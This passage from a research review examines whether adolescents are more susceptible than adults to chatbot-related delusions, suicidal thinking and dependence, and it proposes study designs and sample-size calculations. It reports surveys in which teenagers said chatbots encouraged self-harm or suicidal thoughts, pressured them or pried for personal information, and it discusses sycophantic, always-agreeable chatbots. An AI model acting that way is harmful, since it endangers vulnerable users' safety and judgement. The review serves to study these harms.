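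Of these circumstances, privacy and free time mainly increase exposure, while money mainly makes the consequences worse. Regular contact with someone who disagrees with the chatbot can lower susceptibility itself, because the same conversation then does less harm. A 12-year-old could therefore be more gullible than her older brother but less susceptible overall, because she tells her mother what the chatbot says and her mother can disagree with it.

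This protection often weakens at about 18. A student who leaves home loses much of her family's supervision just as she enters the years when psychosis most often begins. Young adults are therefore at least as much of a concern as adolescents when it comes to delusions, even if young adults are less credulous.

### The comparison with cannabis

People who think adolescents are more susceptible to chatbots often point to cannabis, which researchers have linked to psychosis for decades. McDonald, Kurdyak and colleagues (2024), in *Age-dependent association of cannabis use with risk of psychotic disorder*, followed 11,363 people in Ontario who had answered a survey between the ages of 12 and 24. At ages 12 to 19, new psychotic disorders were 11.2 times as common among those who had reported using cannabis in the past year. At ages 20 to 33, the ratio was 1.3, a difference that could easily be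 due to chance.

If those ratios were right, the choice of scale would hardly matter. They would mean 102 added cases per 100,000 adolescents and 9 per 100,000 young adults, given the invented background rates of 10 and 30 per 100,000. But only 1.2% of participants developed a psychotic disorder, so the estimate for adolescents is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6 to 27.3. When McDonald and colleagues grouped users by how often they took the drug and left out the survey weights, they found a link at both ages.

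The age bands also refer to when people fell ill, not when they used cannabis. Someone who reported using it at 17 and became psychotic at 22 counts in the older band. The study therefore doesn't directly compare adolescent use with adult use.

A much larger study, *Adolescent Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychotic, Bipolar, Depressive, and Anxiety Disorders* (Young-Wolff, Cortez and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 463,396 Californians who had answered questions about cannabis between the ages of 13 and 17. New psychotic disorders were 2.19 times as common among users. The links with depression and anxiety faded by the early twenties, but the link with psychosis showed no detectable weakening. Participants reported their cannabis use only in adolescence, so this study can't compare adolescent use with adult use either.

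Studies that compare adolescents with adults give mixed results. *Variations of cannabis-related adverse mental health and addiction outcomes*, a review, describes one in which daily cannabis use tripled the rate of new psychosis in adolescents and doubled it in adults. These ratios happen to match those in the invented example, and we can't tell from them which group had more added cases. The review also covers two experiments in which adults had stronger psychotic-like effects than adolescents immediately after taking cannabis.

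*The CannTeen Study* (Lawn, Mokrysz and colleagues, 2022) came closest to separating susceptibility from exposure. It compared cannabis users aged 16 to 17 with users aged 26 to 29, both using about four days a week, and compared each group with people of the same age who had rarely or never used it. Users had more psychotic-like symptoms than non-users, and adolescents had more than adults. But the gap between users and non-users was not significantly larger in adolescents, so the study did not clearly show that they were more susceptible.

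The result for dependence was different, with the odds of a severe cannabis use disorder about 3.5 times as high for adolescent users as for adult users. Some of that difference may still reflect exposure, because the adolescents took 1.1 grams on a day of use and the adults 0.6 grams. Matching chatbot users by how many days a week they log on would also leave differences in exposure, since one person might stay for ten minutes and another for three hours.

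Reverse causation is possible with cannabis too. *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* describes a study in which psychotic symptoms at age 13 predicted cannabis use at 16 and 19.

Young-Wolff and colleagues suggest that cannabis may harm adolescents because its main active ingredient acts on receptors that are abundant in the developing brain. Chatbots have no such chemical effect, so the biological part of the comparison does not hold. Any special risk to adolescents would have to come from what they believe, feel and do in response to words. The cannabis results are therefore more useful for designing a study of chatbots than for predicting its findings.

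### The comparison with social media

Social media looks like a closer match, because it also works through words, pictures and approval. The UMass Chan article describes the risks as comparable and warns against waiting until the harm is entrenched, as it says happened with social media. However, da Silva Pinho and colleagues note that a decade of research on social media and mental health has given inconsistent results. They attribute this partly to studies that relied on people's estimates of their own screen time, which are poor predictors of recorded screen time.

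A sycophantic chatbot also hardly ever withholds praise, whereas likes come from classmates and strangers and can dwindle. The adolescents in the Instagram research reacted especially badly when that happened. In the learning model that da Silva Pinho and colleagues used, mood rises when a person gets more approval than expected, so praise that always comes should gradually lose its effect.

On the other hand, a teenager who finds rejection painful might prefer a companion that never rejects him. He would then use it more, and perhaps find it harder to stop. The social media evidence therefore gives some reason to expect more dependence among adolescents, but little reason to expect more delusions.

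### Suicidal thinking and dependence

The ages at which psychosis begins are a poor guide to the risk of suicidal thinking, which often accompanies depression. *Lifetime incidence and age of onset of mental disorders* analyses Finnish health records, in which new psychiatric diagnoses peak at ages 15 to 18 in girls, with a smaller peak at 20 in boys. Mood and anxiety disorders are the most common diagnoses at both peaks, so adolescent girls may have a high background risk of suicidal thoughts at an age when psychosis is still uncommon.

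Poor impulse control probably matters more for suicide than for delusions. A delusion may take weeks to build, which leaves time for someone to step in, but a suicidal crisis can become dangerous within hours. If an adolescent is more likely to act during those hours, the same bad reply could do more harm to him than to an adult. Nagata and colleagues also draw on a theory that people become suicidal when they feel they don't belong and are a burden to others. Relying on a chatbot could replace friendships and make a person less likely to ask for help. That could happen at any age, though they suggest the upheavals of adolescence may increase the risk.

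Comparisons by age should include young adults, because depression begins more often between 18 and 24 than between 14 and 17. Suicide is much rarer in children under 13, so even a large relative increase would mean few added deaths, which makes comparing risks as ratios especially misleading at this age.

The developmental argument is most convincing for dependence. Sensitivity to approval and weak impulse control could both make a chatbot harder to give up, and the cannabis research also suggests that adolescents are more susceptible to dependence. Younger children also become attached to chatbots, but their parents usually control the device, and studies lasting one or two sessions can't show whether the attachment persists. Addictive disorders more often begin in young adulthood than in adolescence, perhaps partly because young adults can get drugs and alcohol more easily, whereas a 14-year-old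 can get access to a chatbot as easily as a young adult can.

Dependence may also harm adolescents more than adults, even if adolescents are no more likely to become dependent. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that teenagers learn to get along with others partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and that an always agreeable chatbot could deprive them of that practice. A 35-year-old who withdraws from other people for a year to talk to a chatbot has old friendships and habits to return to, whereas a 14-year-old may miss learning how to make up after a quarrel.

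## What studies of different ages have found

Studies of young chatbot users can test some of these expectations, but most measure exposure or how much people like and trust a chatbot. Few measure harm, and very few use the same questions for adolescents and adults.

### How much each age group uses chatbots

American adolescents use chatbots about as often as young adults do, and more often than older adults. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, cite a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, cite a survey in which about a third of adults aged 18 to 29 used one daily, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those aged 65 and over.

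Estimates of daily use vary. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 by cyberbullying researchers Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. The share who had ever used a chatbot, 60.2%, was close to Pew's figure, but only 11.4% used one every day or nearly every day. Dividing a count of adolescent cases by the number of daily users would therefore give a rate two and a half times as high with this survey as with Pew's.

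The same amount of chatbot use can also involve different activities at different ages. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, 2026) analysed what 3,363 American children and adolescents typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025. Everything one person typed into one app on one day was counted as a single record. About 62% of these records involved using the chatbot as a tool, such as for homework, while 15% involved sexual role-play, 15% violence and 8% romantic role-play. Tool use was more common among older adolescents, and the other three were relatively more common among younger users.

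Those records come from devices on which parents had installed a monitoring app, and these parents may already have been worried about their child. The study included no adults and did not measure anyone's mental health. It does suggest that a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old who both spend an hour a day with a chatbot would not have exactly the same exposure.

More young people are also asking chatbots about their mental health. In early 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13.1% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). In a second survey of 1,009 people that November, the figure was 19.2%. Part of the rise may come from the wording, because the second survey's question also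 included feeling stressed.

Nearly all of the increase was among minors. The share rose only from 22.2% to 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, which implies that it roughly doubled among those under 18, from about 8% to about 16%. This split is approximate because the first survey included only 147 people aged 18 or over.

Regular use doesn't seem to have grown. The share of everyone surveyed who sought such advice at least monthly stayed at a little over 8%, while the share among those who had sought it fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The growth came from people who had asked once or only occasionally.

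### Reports of harmful messages

Hinduja and Patchin asked about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots, and 47.1% of users reported at least one. Florida Atlantic University also describes this figure as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, but *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of those who had used a chatbot. If that is right, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed reported at least one bad experience.

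The most common complaint, from 32.3% of users, was that a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable. About 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. Among the most serious experiences, Nagata and colleagues found that 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that it had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Thirteen-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to report several experiences, including these two, although they were no more likely to use chatbots.

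Teenagers who report a bad message have not necessarily suffered psychological injury. The 47.1% would include a girl who feels uneasy when a chatbot asks which school she goes to and closes the app, but might miss a boy who gets only affectionate messages and gradually stops seeing his friends. "Encouraged" could also cover anything from a direct suggestion to a villain's line in a horror story. To measure injury, the researchers would have had to ask what happened afterwards, such as whether the teenager became more suicidal or needed treatment.

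Even if every answer is accurate, the higher rates at 13 are evidence of greater exposure to bad messages, not of greater susceptibility.

Careless or joking answers could also produce an age gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of users at every age had received a certain kind of message, but that 10% of 13-year-olds and 3% of 17-year-olds ticked "yes" to everything. The measured rates would then be 14.5% and about 8%. Such answers especially distort the measured rates of rare experiences. Boys reported more of the harms and were also more likely to report each reason for using chatbots, including friendship and emotional support. That could reflect heavier use or a greater tendency to answer "yes".

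A survey without adults can't show whether adolescents are worse off than adults. If 47% of 40-year-old users would also report at least one of the 13 experiences, the figure for teenagers would be evidence about chatbots but not about age.

Trust in a chatbot's advice is closer to susceptibility, because bad advice may do more harm to someone who believes it. Research by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media use, also compared teenagers with one another. It found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to believe a chatbot's advice, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*.

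### Warm and plain chatbots at ages 11 to 15

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects what children think of it. They recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15. Parents and children all read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot warmly tells the student that it cares and promises to always listen. In the other, it is kind but plain, points out that AI has no feelings, and describes what students in this situation often experience. Both chatbots encourage the student to talk to the group.

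| Children's average rating, from 1 to 5 | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two chatbots equally helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant after adjusting for the children's characteristics. That conclusion is doubtful, because the difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. With this many children, a simple comparison of the two averages would also show a clear advantage for the warm chatbot. Children may therefore prefer it partly because it seems more useful.

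About two-thirds of the children who expressed a view preferred the warm chatbot. These children scored higher on anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6) than those who preferred the plain one, on scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Their parents also rated their family relationships as poorer (46.6 against 51.9). The two groups did not clearly differ in depression.

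Only about 35 children preferred the plain chatbot, so these differences are imprecise. Participants also chose after a few minutes of reading, without talking to either chatbot. Anxious children may like a warm chatbot because it would comfort them, because they would come to depend on it, or both.

Younger children trusted the warm chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Younger children also liked the plain chatbot slightly more than older ones did, and found it more helpful. If these weak links are real, they suggest that younger children are a little more positive about chatbots in general, rather than especially responsive to warmth.

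Parents were less likely than children to prefer the warm chatbot (53.4% against 66.8% of those who expressed a view) and more likely to prefer the plain one (28.8% against 13.8%). This gap is not an age difference in susceptibility, because preferring a chatbot is not a harm. Also, according to the study's stated aims, the parents were choosing for their child, so some may have liked the warm chatbot themselves but wanted the plain one for their child. According to the description of the procedure, however, everyone chose for their own use.

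The parents also rated both chatbots on the same five scales, but Kim and colleagues analysed only the children's answers. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether children feel closer to a warm chatbot than adults do.

### Following adolescents over time

In *AI Technology panic* (2024), the study of Chinese adolescents mentioned earlier, Huang, Lai and colleagues found that anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. They surveyed 5,057 adolescents in spring 2022 and 3,843 of them again that autumn. The average age was 13. They measured dependence with five statements, including one about feeling anxious and upset when unable to use AI. The share above their cut-off rose from 17.1% to 24.2%.

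Students whose depression score was one standard deviation higher in spring had a dependence score 0.104 standard deviations higher in autumn, after adjustment for their earlier dependence. The figure for anxiety was 0.078. Dependence did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety, with an estimate of 0.018 for each. Huang and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for these effects, but their p-values imply a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.05 for each of the two estimates of 0.018. They count anything from 0.03 as a small effect, so their result does not rule out a small harm.

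The results provide little evidence about today's chatbots. The questionnaire defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and other voice assistants, and ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, months after the first survey. The definition printed in the paper mentions ChatGPT, so students must have seen different wording in the spring. Most students were probably thinking of programs that set alarms and answered simple questions. Two surveys several months apart could also miss a delusion that builds up and fades within a few weeks.

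Students who used AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone tended to become more dependent, but those who used it for entertainment or information did not. This result may hold for newer products. Nagata and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of young adults, where using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, and using it for learning was associated with less. Hours of use alone may therefore be a poor measure of exposure.

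More recent research doesn't settle whether dependence or anxiety comes first. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) surveyed students three times and found no simple path from dependence to later anxiety. But its questions were partly about competitive pressure and fear of being replaced by AI, so its results can't be compared with those for 13-year-olds. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI, but it surveyed them only once.

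### Benefits in the same studies

Most young people in RAND's second survey who had asked a chatbot about their mental health found the advice helpful (66.7% somewhat helpful and 25.0% very helpful). Ratings did not clearly differ by age, but only 23 of these users were aged 12 to 14. McBain and colleagues caution that people may rate advice highly because it flatters them.

Caroline Figueroa, a health researcher, and her collaborators interviewed 48 people aged 14 to 22, who turned to chatbots partly because other people weren't always available or seemed more judgemental. Many also saw the risks. One girl did not want to become attached because "if the servers shut down, I'm just out of luck". Several wanted chatbots to disagree with them more. Users who recognise sycophancy may be less easily misled by it. This was true of wary users in the mathematical model of a delusional spiral, but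 nobody has tested it in adolescents.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports similar accounts in an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts that probably came from teenagers. A language model guessed the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of teachers and parents. The writers described companion chatbots as a source of comfort and a place to explore their identity or rehearse a difficult conversation. They also described losing sleep, neglecting schoolwork and grieving when a company changed a character. Some felt guilt or distress even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common the benefits or problems are.

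These benefits complicate any comparison by age. A 14-year-old who can't get to a therapist without telling her parents may gain more from a sensible chatbot than an adult who can book an appointment.

### The same questions for two age groups

*Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* is one of the few studies to survey both minors and adults. Adolescents and their parents answered the same questions about AI. About 22% of the adolescents at least occasionally asked it for advice on how to behave, compared with 12% of the parents. The adolescents also used it more for school or work and trusted the security of their data more. These are differences in exposure and trust, and the study did not measure harm.

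The newest comparison leaves out minors. In December 2025, Greenwood and Shang surveyed 361 American chatbot users in two age groups.

| Average score | Ages 18 to 24 | Ages 48 to 54 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they use chatbots (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | Yes |
| Comfort from chatbots (1 to 7) | 3.50 | 3.11 | Yes |
| Finding chatbots easier to deal with than people (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 3.75 | No |
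| Loneliness (3 to 9) | 5.68 | 4.88 | Yes |
| Worry about close relationships (1 to 5) | 3.01 | 2.25 | Yes |

The difference in comfort is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so neither group agreed on average that chatbots comforted them. The younger group also used chatbots more, which could explain the difference even if younger people are no more susceptible.

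Greenwood and Shang then checked whether emotional vulnerability mattered more in younger people. In the younger group, but not the older one, lonelier participants found chatbots easier to deal with than people. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.081), and it was the strongest result from six such tests. If the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about 40% of the time. The other five tests showed no sign of an age difference.

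The six tests measured how often people used a chatbot, or whether they found it comforting or easy to talk to. None of these is in itself a harm, so the tests did not measure susceptibility to harm.

### Which harms and ages researchers have compared

The table lists the closest comparisons for each outcome, including the experiment described earlier in which children and adults tried to recognise AI-made texts and pictures.

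| Outcome | Ages compared on the same measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking AI for advice on behaviour | Adolescents and their parents | More common in adolescents |
| Recognising AI-made material | 6 to 10, and adults | Children did worse |
| Comfort from chatbots | 18 to 24, and 48 to 54 | Slightly greater in the younger group |
| Trust in a warm chatbot | 11 to 15 | Slightly greater at younger ages |
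| Receiving harmful messages, including encouragement of self-harm | 13 to 17 | More reports at age 13 |
| Emotional dependence | No comparison of adolescents with adults | Unknown |
| Suicidal thoughts or acts after chatbot use | No comparison of adolescents with adults | Unknown |
| Delusions or psychosis | No comparison that includes anyone under 17 | Unknown for adolescents |

The most important outcomes have the least evidence. The Vanderbilt patients were all 17 or older, and the survey that linked psychosis risk to intensive chatbot use covered only ages 18 to 25. Researchers have studied dependence separately in adolescents and adults, with different questionnaires and products. No published study appears to have compared how often adolescents and adults with similar chatbot use became dependent, suicidal or deluded.

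## Population studies that could measure susceptibility by age

The most direct way to compare susceptibility across ages is to follow many people who start out mentally well, record their chatbot use, and see who is harmed. Nobody has done this, and a full version may never be practical, but it is a useful standard for judging cheaper designs.

### The ideal study

Participants would range in age from about 10 to 60. Before any of them used chatbots heavily, clinicians would ask about past illness, family history, drug use, sleep and loneliness. Without this assessment, researchers could later mistake someone who was already falling ill for someone a chatbot had harmed. Software would then record every conversation on every product, along with the time and the model used. Nagata and colleagues recommend automatic recording because it relies less on people's own reports and can distinguish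 bedtime use from use during school hours.

Every few months, clinicians would interview all participants in the same way for psychosis, mania, suicidal crises and dependence, without knowing how much each person used chatbots. Researchers could then compare 15-year-olds with 40-year-olds who used chatbots for the same amount of time and the same purposes. They would report both risk ratios and added cases, because one age group can have the higher ratio while the other has more added cases. They would group people by their age when they used the chatbot, not when they fell ill.

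Even this study would have trouble finding comparable children and adults. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots. A 30-year-old office worker who has avoided them for four years may be unusually sceptical of technology, while it is ordinary for a ten-year-old never to have used one. Recruiting light users as well as non-users would reduce this problem.

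Comparing people of different ages in the same year is better than following the same people as they grow up, because chatbots also change over those years. A study that followed 15-year-olds until they were 25 would compare their teenage use of today's models with their adult use of models that don't exist yet.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many participants fall ill, not on how many take part. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If *a* heavy users and *b* light users fall ill, the variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is about 1/*a* + 1/*b*. To detect a doubled rate, that sum must be no larger than

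(ln 2)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 0.48 / 7.85 = 0.061.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% threshold and 80% power. If the cases split evenly, each group needs about 33 cases, or about 65 in total.

Comparing two ages takes more cases because heavy and light users at each age make four groups. The variance is the sum of four fractions, so each group needs about 65 cases, for a total of about 260, four times as many as before.

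The table converts these totals into person-years (one person followed for one year). It uses a rate of 27 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, close to the average Jongsma and colleagues found for adults.

| Question | Cases | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Does heavy use double the rate? | 65 | 240,000 |
| Is one age group's rate ratio twice the other's? | 260 | 970,000 |
| Is one age group's rate ratio 1.5 times the other's? | 760 | 2.8 million |

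A million person-years is an optimistic estimate, because cases won't split evenly. Suppose researchers follow equal numbers of adolescents and adults, a tenth of each group are heavy users, and heavy use doubles the risk for adolescents but doesn't change it for adults. They would need about 2.1 million person-years. If adolescents also have half the adults' background rate, which is roughly what the ages of onset suggest, the figure rises to about 2.8 million.

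For comparison, Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt search covered 215,712 patients and found only 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The Central Denmark Region has 1.4 million residents, so its health records accumulate enough person-years in about two years, but they don't show who uses chatbots heavily.

Studies of more common harms can be far smaller. If a hypothetical 2% of participants became dependent on a chatbot each year, a study would need only 13,000 person-years of follow-up to observe 260 cases. We may therefore learn whether adolescents are more susceptible to dependence years before we learn the same about psychosis.

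### Cohorts with repeated assessments

A cohort study assesses the same people repeatedly. Researchers could ask several thousand adolescents and adults the same questions every month and have an app record their chatbot use. This would show whether heavy use usually comes before distress or after it, and whether the order differs by age. Monthly questions could also catch brief problems that the two surveys in the Chinese study of AI dependence may have missed.

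Among 10,000 people followed for three years, researchers would expect only about eight first episodes of psychosis. They could instead recruit people who already have mild symptoms. If 5% of these people became psychotic each year, again an invented rate, 5,200 person-years of follow-up would be enough. But clinics for people at high risk mostly see teenagers and young adults, which would leave few older adults for comparison. The results also might not apply to people without symptoms.

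Dropout can also bias the results. A participant who comes to believe that the researchers are spying on him will probably delete their app, so the study may miss a case it was designed to find. If parents keep sick teenagers in the study but nobody does the same for adults, adolescents will seem to be harmed more often. Researchers could find some of the missing cases by checking hospital records for everyone who drops out.

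The questions must also mean the same thing at every age. Nagata and colleagues reproduce an 11-item questionnaire on AI dependence that includes an item about trouble completing "work or other responsibilities" without AI. A 14-year-old who can't finish her homework and a lawyer who can't finish a contract might give the same answer, though their problems are different. No item covers whether the chatbot has replaced friends.

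### Health records linked to chat logs

Doctors' notes contain diagnoses but little about what a chatbot wrote. Linking the notes to chat logs, which lack diagnoses, would let researchers see whether the conversations changed before the first symptoms or only afterwards.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University are attempting this. UCSF announced the study in January 2026 and said it would start later that year. The teams planned to compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records. By autumn, the researchers were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs, according to UCSF Magazine. Neither account gives the participants' ages, the number enrolled or any results.

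The study mainly aims to find signs of illness in the logs, such as changes in a patient's word choice or in how much they write. Sarma, who leads it, hopes companies could use these markers to restrict access during a crisis or, for children, to alert parents. A marker can be useful whether or not the chatbot contributed to the illness. For example, if people write much longer messages at night as mania begins, that change could help identify a crisis even if the mania caused it.

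To measure susceptibility by age, the study would have to enrol adolescents as well as adults. It would also need people who used chatbots as heavily as the patients did but stayed well. Patients who come to a clinic are already unwell, so their logs can't show how often the same use does no harm. For comparison, researchers could recruit the patients' siblings, or patients from other parts of the hospital, matched by age and amount of use.

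The need for consent could distort a comparison between age groups. An adolescent would usually need a parent's permission, and a 15-year-old may refuse to share sexual role-play with anyone connected to her parents. Suppose chatbots worsened illness in 10% of both adolescent and adult patients. If only a fifth of the affected adolescents shared their logs, but half of all other patients did, the study would find harm in 10% of adults and about 4% of adolescents.

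The same problem is worse in collections of volunteered logs. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the Human Line Project had almost 450 stories by June, more of them from men than from women. This could mean that men are harmed more often or are more willing to submit their stories.

Searching existing clinical notes is cheaper than asking for chat logs. Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* proposes to use anonymised records to measure how often notes mention chatbots and which patients use them, and to review the records of people with psychosis for signs of a link to chatbot use. Such a study can cover a whole service without consent bias, but its results depend on what staff ask. If staff routinely ask 15-year-olds about chatbots but rarely ask 50-year-olds, young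 people will appear to have more cases.

### Heavier and lighter weeks in the same person

Heavy users differ from light users in ways that researchers can't fully measure. To address this, researchers can compare each person's weeks of heavier use with their weeks of lighter use. Genes, childhood and personality stay the same from week to week, so they can't explain a difference between those weeks.

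As an invented example, 200 adults and 200 adolescents each have one suicidal crisis during a year in which they use a chatbot heavily for 13 weeks and lightly for 39. If use made no difference, a quarter of the crises, or 50 in each group, would fall in the heavy weeks. Suppose that 80 of the adults' crises and 100 of the adolescents' crises did so. The rate ratios would be

adults: (80 / 13) / (120 / 39) = 2

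adolescents: (100 / 13) / (100 / 39) = 3.

Weeks of heavy use would double the risk for adults and triple it for adolescents, which would suggest that adolescents are more susceptible. But even with 400 crises, the difference between the two ratios would barely be statistically significant at the 5% level. The method also gives only ratios, so researchers would need data from another source on how common crises are at each age to work out the number of added cases.

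Anything that varies from week to week can still distort the results. A break-up could cause both the crisis and the long nights with a chatbot. Early mania could make someone use a chatbot more before anyone recognised the illness. Researchers can partly deal with this by excluding chatbot use in the two weeks before the crisis. However, early symptoms can last for months, in which case a gap of a few weeks is too short.

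A similar problem arises with adolescents, whose weeks of heaviest use may fall in the school holidays, when they have no exams and can sleep late. If holidays protect them, the harm from heavy use will look smaller than it is. Researchers should therefore compare holiday weeks with other holiday weeks.

The method suits events that can recur and come on quickly, such as suicidal crises or sleepless nights, but it suits a first psychosis poorly because that happens only once and the delusion may take months to form.

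### Changes of model

When a company replaces its model, millions of people get a different chatbot on the same day without choosing it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. If GPT-4o did more harm than GPT-5, mental health crises among ChatGPT users should have fallen afterwards relative to those among non-users. A larger fall in adolescents than in adults with similar use would suggest that GPT-4o had harmed adolescents more.

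Unlike an age limit, a model change can affect adolescents and adults at the same time, so it is one of the few natural events that allow a direct comparison. The comparison requires that both groups received the same change. After users complained about losing GPT-4o, OpenAI let paying subscribers return to it, and adults are probably more likely to pay. The change also came in August, just before school starts in much of the United States. Later that month, the Raine lawsuit drew heavy press coverage, which could have led parents and doctors to report more cases. Researchers would need to know which model each person used and compare the results with those from the same months in other years.

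This opportunity is disappearing, because once a company gives teenagers a separate version of its product, a new model no longer changes the product in the same way for a 16-year-old and a 30-year-old. The best data for this design are therefore probably from 2024 and 2025, and the companies already have them.

### Age limits in force by December 2026

Separate versions for minors and adults create another kind of natural experiment, because turning 18 sharply changes the product a person uses but hardly changes the person. The main American limits began at different times and restrict different things.

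| Limit | In force since | Effect on minors |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's rule | November 2025 | No open-ended chats with characters |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Stronger protections on suicide, self-harm, and romantic or sexual chats |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that the user should take a break |
| New York's companion chatbot law | November 2025 | Mostly the same protections as adults |

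Character.AI's rule is the strictest, since it removed the company's main product for everyone under 18, but a new owner could change both the rule and the product. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) it named a winning bidder that would keep the platform running. The sale still faced a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

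OpenAI's limit changes what ChatGPT offers teenagers but still lets them use it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) gives the age range as 13 to 17. Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026) reported that the rollout began on 18 August and that OpenAI said it would try to enrol all young users automatically. ChatGPT had already had parental controls since September 2025, so protection did not begin on a single date.

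The rules have kept changing since. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that teenagers will also lose access to practical details about weapons, and that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations fixated on violence. A study that treats "after August 2026" as a single period would mix several versions of the limit.

Chatbot laws vary by state, and there is no general federal limit. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the bills had specific provisions for minors. Some of these laws may not take effect until later. Mills Rodrigo describes laws in Washington and Oregon with tighter requirements for users whom a company suspects of being minors.

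Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that a patchwork of state laws will make compliance harder without protecting children well. Differences between states are useful to researchers, though. If California's reminders reduce harm, 17-year-olds there should do better after January 2026 than 17-year-olds in a similar state without such a law. But companies may find it simpler to apply one state's rules nationwide, leaving no difference to study.

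### Comparing people just under and just over 18

Researchers can't just compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds after a limit begins, because at 18 many people leave school, move away from home and transfer to adult mental health services. Any of these changes could affect how often they fall ill or appear in the records. Researchers therefore also need to measure the gap between the two ages before the limit. Here is an invented example for Character.AI's rule.

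| Emergency visits for self-harm per 100,000 a year | Before the limit | After the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 17 | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| Age 18 | 600 | 605 | +5 |

The rate at 18 was already higher before the limit, so that gap is not evidence about the effects of chatbots. The rate at 18 rose by 5, and the rate at 17 would probably have done the same without the limit. It fell by 20 instead, so the estimated effect is −20 − 5 = −25, or 25 fewer visits per 100,000. This assumes that nothing else, such as a new school counselling programme, affected the two ages differently at the same time.

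Even a limit that completely ended heavy use might have an effect this small. If 5% of 17-year-olds were heavy users and heavy use doubled their risk, ending it would lower the overall rate at 17 by only about 5%, as in the table. Detecting such a fall takes about 53,000 cases across the four groups.

In a country with four million people of each age, the rates in the table would produce about 87,000 visits in the year before the limit and the year after it, so the study is feasible for self-harm. At 27 per 100,000, there would be only about 4,300 first episodes of psychosis, so researchers would need to identify heavy users and study them instead of the whole age group.

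False ages make the effect look even smaller. State attorneys general put the number of American Character.AI accounts at more than 21 million, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The 2.1 million are accounts whose owners declared an age under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*), and the states say the company may have filed other children's data as adult data.

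Companies can establish age by asking for a birth date, estimating age from behaviour, or checking a document such as a driving licence. Asking for a birth date is easy to evade, and estimating age can also restrict adults by mistake. If a quarter of 17-year-olds escaped the limit and the company wrongly restricted a tenth of 18-year-olds, the gap in the example would shrink by about a third and the study would need more than twice as many cases.

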